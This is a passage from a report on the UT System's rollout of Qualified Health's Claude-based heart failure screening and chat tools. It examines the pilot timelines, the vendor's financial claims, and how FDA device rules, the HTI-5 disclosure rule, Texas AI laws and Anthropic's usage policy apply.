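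The program also funds AI projects unrelated to Qualified Health. UT System's *UT REAL Health AI Pilot Program Phase I Funds 12 Projects* announced $3.6 million for 12 projects, chosen from 120 proposals. One of them, at UT Southwestern, aims to automate registry abstraction, the work that Carta sells. The project's title describes its AI as "uncertainty-aware", which would help with a weakness Carta found in Claude, that it tends to answer when it should decline.

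UT System's *UT REAL Health AI Pilot Program* asked the pilots for demonstrable outcomes by October 2026, partly to "support continued legislative funding". The projects were supposed to last 12 to 18 months and could start in March at the earliest. That leaves about seven months before the deadline, which is long enough to count hours saved or appointments kept but usually too short to learn whether patients are healthier. Tying the deadline to funding also gives the teams a reason to present their best early numbers.

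### What is running, and where

| Tool | Where it is running | Planned reach | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart screening | UTMB, by January 21, 2026 | The whole system, with five more specialties | Claude |
| Secure chat | Across the health institutions; at UTHealth Houston since February 20, 2026 | All eight institutions | Several, not named |
| Web search on the same platform | UTMB, since April 2026 | More than 130,000 clinicians and staff | Anthropic is a partner |
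| OpenEvidence, a separate product | UTMB, since March 2026 | UTMB | Not part of the Qualified Health platform |

The UT System pays for the Houston chat tool, which is free to students, faculty and staff. In *New free AI platform coming to campus community Feb. 20*, Raynor-Keck suggested using it to edit writing, check billing codes and compose clinical notes. From March, staff could also get custom agents that carry out tasks on their own. UTHealth Houston's *Qualified Health Training* confirms the launch went ahead. The university says the tool offers "multiple AI models" but doesn't name them, so we can't infer much about how many people use Claude from the tool's total number of users.

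Raynor-Keck also wrote that the platform delivers "accurate, grounded responses without hallucinations". No language model fits that description, and McCaffrey has acknowledged a "non-zero" rate of invented answers in the tools UTMB uses. The privacy terms are more credible. Data stays within UTHealth Houston's environment, and Qualified Health may not sell it or use it to train models. Those terms help the university comply with HIPAA but do not affect the accuracy of the answers.

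On April 15, 2026, UTMB announced web search for its clinicians and staff and credited the work to Qualified Health and Anthropic. Staff can look up a new guideline, a drug safety notice or an insurer's policy on the same platform that handles patient information. Previously they often had to open an ordinary browser, where pasting in a patient's details could break the law. The UT System intends to reach more than 130,000 people. In April, only UTMB had the search tool, but the chat tool was already in place across the system's health institutions.

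UTMB's clinicians have other AI tools for the same purpose. In September, UTMB (2026) announced that OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions with citations to medical research, had been live inside its health record system since March and that its use had grown strongly. A UTMB cardiologist can check the latest advice on spironolactone by asking OpenEvidence or by searching through Qualified Health's platform. An increase in AI use at UTMB therefore may not involve Claude.

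### The five specialties planned for the end of 2026

In January, the companies said that by the end of 2026 the screening would extend to primary care and to vascular, gastrointestinal, rheumatology and neurology patients. There is no public sign that it has begun in any of these five areas, or that the heart screening has reached a second institution. Anthropic's case study still described the expansion as a plan on December 3, 2026. An unannounced pilot may be under way, but both companies publicized the first site within weeks and would have good reason to publicize a second.

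The university's own timetable was slower from the start. UT System's roadmap plans to launch chat and three "priority use cases" in 2026, then evaluate pilots and expand them across the institutions in 2027. It doesn't name the three use cases or mention the five specialties. The companies' date may have been a target that the university never adopted.

A delay wouldn't necessarily be bad news, because each specialty needs its own criteria and its own test. According to Anthropic, the project deliberately started with cardiology because the specialty has well-established diagnostic criteria, clear guidelines and proven treatments. Some of the other work may be just as simple. McCaffrey's example from vascular medicine is an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, that nobody has flagged. A radiologist's report often gives its size, which the software could compare with a threshold. Rheumatologists,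 by contrast, often diagnose from a pattern of symptoms that develops over months and may be described differently by several doctors. Good results in heart failure would be weak evidence that Claude can find those patients.

### What $15 million in "run-rate impact" could mean

In its March 2026 funding announcement, Qualified Health made the most specific financial claim about the Texas work: more than $15 million in "run-rate impact" at UTMB within six months. A run rate is a yearly projection, so a gain of $1.25 million in the latest month would be enough to produce the $15 million figure. If monthly gains had risen steadily from zero to $1.25 million over the six months, the hospital would have gained about $4.4 million in that time, and the other $10.6 million would depend on the pace continuing.

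Qualified Health hasn't disclosed what it counted, which months it used, or what UTMB paid. The announcement mentions "revenue uplift and cost savings" among the company's customers generally, but doesn't specify how much of the UTMB figure is either one. The difference matters because money saved on paperwork is a gain for the health system as a whole, while extra revenue from more complete billing comes from insurers and patients.

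Time savings could produce a large figure without changing the hospital's budget. McCaffrey has said UTMB has 15,000 users. If each saved 20 hours a year, and the company valued an hour at $50, the total would be $15 million. UTMB would spend no less on wages unless it cut hours or avoided hiring. This is only an illustration, but no one can interpret the number without knowing the method behind it.

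Qualified Health makes a stronger claim on its website, where it advertises "$15M in value realized within six months" at an unnamed academic medical center. If this is UTMB, the two versions conflict, because $15 million in six months is a run rate of about $30 million. The same page advertises $37 million in "run-rate value identified in just 10 days" at another customer. Nobody can save $37 million in ten days, so at least some of the company's run-rate figures must include opportunities that the customer hasn't yet acted on.

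Fierce Healthcare repeated the UTMB figure without explaining how it was calculated. McCaffrey said that the return on investment "has already exceeded expectations", which is useful testimony from a customer, but did not specify the return or the expectations. The UTMB figure is also unrelated to the $15 million from the legislature and the $15 million that the regents considered in May, which are public money going into the program.

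### Is the heart screening a medical device?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to help diagnose or treat disease. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts software that advises clinicians if it meets four criteria. FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. FDA issued this version on January 29, eight days after Qualified Health announced that the screening was live, and still listed it as final in September. The guidance isn't binding, but companies follow it closely because it shows when the agency is likely to act. Neither the January 21 release nor Anthropic's case study mentions FDA clearance or explains why the screening wouldn't need it.

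To qualify for the exemption, software must not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from medical sensors and laboratory instruments. The heart screening probably meets this criterion. Claude can take a patient's ejection fraction from the written report of an echocardiogram, and FDA treats such reports as ordinary medical information. A single potassium result in the record is acceptable too. Software that measured the ejection fraction from the ultrasound images would be a device, as is software like UTMB's other heart tool, which looks for calcium on CT scans. If UTMB later added streams of readings from patients' homes, as some follow-up programs in heart failure trials do, it would have to consider whether those readings amount to a "pattern", which FDA distinguishes from occasional measurements at clinic visits.

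The software must also work with medical information about a patient, or with general medical knowledge such as guidelines and published studies. This is the easiest of the four requirements to meet, and the screening uses both kinds of information when it compares notes, test results and prescriptions with guideline criteria.

Next, the software must support or provide recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment. Some of FDA's examples are similar to the Texas system. One is software that gives clinicians the available treatment options for heart failure patients "based on their disease stage and clinical guidelines". Another tells a clinician that a patient belongs to the group for whom a particular cancer drug is approved. Software that makes recommendations directly to patients is a device, but the Texas screening sends its output to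 cardiologists.

Under FDA's 2022 guidance, a flag that names one missing drug could have made the software a device. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) explains that the guidance treated software as a device if it gave a single specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the 2026 guidance, a specific treatment "directive" still fails the test for non-device software, but FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The software is still a device, and FDA could withdraw this policy.

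Elena, the invented patient, stopped spironolactone because of high potassium, so a flag reading "start spironolactone" would be dangerous as well as close to a directive. A better flag would show the old potassium result and list several options, such as a lower dose, another drug, or no change. It would be easier to defend to the FDA and more useful to the cardiologist.

The last criterion is the hardest to judge from outside. The software must let clinicians review the basis of each recommendation for themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. UTMB's screening links its findings to the source record, which clearly helps here. FDA doesn't think software for urgent decisions can meet this criterion, because the clinician wouldn't have time to check, but heart failure drugs rarely have to be changed within minutes.

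Besides links, FDA recommends giving the clinician a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the software, which data it used, and how well the software performed in studies. In the agency's example of software for kidney failure, the clinician can see which guideline the software applies, how the patient matches it, and whether any expected information was missing. In Elena's case, the software should show the cardiologist if it found no recent kidney test or if her ejection fraction was years old. Qualified Health may give UTMB's cardiologists all of this. FDA recommends making the information available to the intended user, not to the public, and it allows companies to satisfy the law in other ways.

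Based on the public evidence, the heart screening probably either falls outside FDA's device rules or is in an area where the agency has chosen not to enforce them. In either case, FDA does not have to check the system's accuracy before a hospital uses it. The four criteria also do not protect patients whom the software overlooks, even though FDA's definition of automation bias includes "failing to act because of not being prompted to do so".

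Whether the exemption applies could change as the screening expands. A tool that reads a radiologist's report of an aneurysm should be treated the same way as the heart screening, but one that measures the aneurysm on the scan would be a device. In neurology, a list of patients who might benefit from a preventive drug would probably qualify for the exemption, while an alert that someone may be having a stroke would not.

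### Why registry abstraction is different

Carta's Lighthouse probably doesn't need the exemption for clinical advice, because its answers go to a registry and don't guide the patient's treatment. The 2016 law separately excludes administrative software, including software that handles information about patient populations.

The rules that apply therefore depend on how the hospital uses the model's answer, even when the model and the sentence it reads are the same. If a hospital used Lighthouse's output to warn doctors that current patients had left without aspirin, that use would count as treatment advice and would have to meet the four criteria. HIPAA applies in both cases. The registries' own audits are the main check on the accuracy of registry data.

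### The federal disclosure rule and HTI-5

A second federal rule deals with transparency. The US government certifies electronic record systems and other health software, and developers who supply predictive AI as part of a certified product must disclose details about it, a requirement known as the AI "model card". According to Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification*, these disclosures are meant to show hospitals how a tool's makers developed, trained and validated it.

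The government has proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would abolish the requirement. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a fact sheet from the federal health technology office (ASTP/ONC), describes the wider package as a way to reduce burden and costs for developers and providers. The fact sheet still called HTI-5 a proposed rule in August 2026, the latest date for which its status is clear. The requirement stays in force until the government publishes a final rule, and Drummond Group advised developers not to remove their disclosures early. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the model card provisions would end on the day of publication.

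The outcome may make little difference to the Texas screening. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the duty covers AI tools that developers supply as part of certified health software. UTMB's cardiologists log in to Qualified Health's own platform, and neither company has described it as certified. If it isn't, the duty doesn't apply to the screening now, so HTI-5 would take nothing away. Hospitals would lose more information about the AI built into their record systems than about the screening.

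That leaves FDA's voluntary recommendations on explaining the software as the closest thing to a federal transparency standard for the screening. UT System could set its own standard, since its model management workgroup already plans standardized documentation for the AI its institutions use.

### What Texas requires of clinicians

Two Texas laws bear more directly on the screening. Senate Bill 1188, whose AI provisions took effect on September 1, 2025, allows health practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations on treatment based on a patient's record. Practitioners must act within the limits of their licenses, review all records created with AI in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards, and tell their patients that they use the technology. Violations can bring civil penalties of $5,000 to $250,000, depending on intent.

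This fits the heart screening well. If a cardiologist relies on a flag when deciding whether Elena should try spironolactone again, he is using a recommendation based on her record. He has to check what the software produced, and Elena should be told that AI played a part. Norden says clinicians review every output, which matches the duty to check. The January release and the case study don't explain how UTMB meets the duty to tell patients.

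The law doesn't prescribe specific wording, so a general notice in the papers that patients sign at hospital registration would probably satisfy its text, though few patients would remember it when a cardiologist's office called. The law's requirements are less clear for the hundreds of thousands of people whose records the software reads but doesn't flag, since no practitioner has used a recommendation about them.

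The law can also apply to the chat tool. On Qualified Health's website, an unnamed physician says the chat assistant suggested an overactive thyroid as the cause of a puzzling blood test result, which a further test confirmed. In Texas that would be a diagnostic use, with the same duties to review and disclose, whereas asking the assistant to shorten an email would not be. A hospital can list the patients in its heart screening, but it will find it much harder to know which of its thousands of chat users have used the assistant for diagnosis.

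House Bill 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires government agencies to tell consumers when they are interacting with an AI system. When AI is used in a health service or treatment, the provider must give the patient this notice by the day the service begins or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible. The notice must be clear and in plain language.

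The second law applies less clearly to the heart screening. Its definition of a governmental entity excludes public universities and their component institutions, which would include UTMB, although its health provision places the duty to notify patients on the provider of the treatment. The required notice also concerns interacting with AI, and a patient whose record Claude reads in the background never interacts with it. The law would apply much more clearly to a chatbot that answered patients' questions. Senate Bill 1188 is the firmer basis for telling patients about AI use in the screening, and one plain notice before treatment could satisfy both laws.

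### Anthropic's own conditions

Anthropic's usage policy, which customers accept when they use Claude, also sets conditions. The version that took effect in September 2025 treats healthcare decisions, diagnosis and patient care as high-risk uses. For these uses, a qualified professional must review Claude's advice before anyone finalizes it or passes it on, and people who receive the output directly must be told that AI helped produce it.

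When Anthropic announced that version, it said these conditions apply to products for consumers, not to dealings between businesses. Qualified Health sells to hospitals, and its list goes to cardiologists, so the conditions may not formally cover the screening. The workflow Norden describes would meet the review requirement anyway. If UTMB had Claude write to patients about their missing drugs, the case for applying both conditions would be much stronger. Carta's answers go to registries, so they are even further from the policy's main concern than the screening is.

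A usage policy is also weaker protection than a law. Anthropic can cut off a customer that breaks the policy, but it earns money from its customers and has promoted this one. A patient harmed by a wrong flag would have to seek redress from the clinician and the hospital, who are legally responsible for her treatment whichever model was used on her chart.
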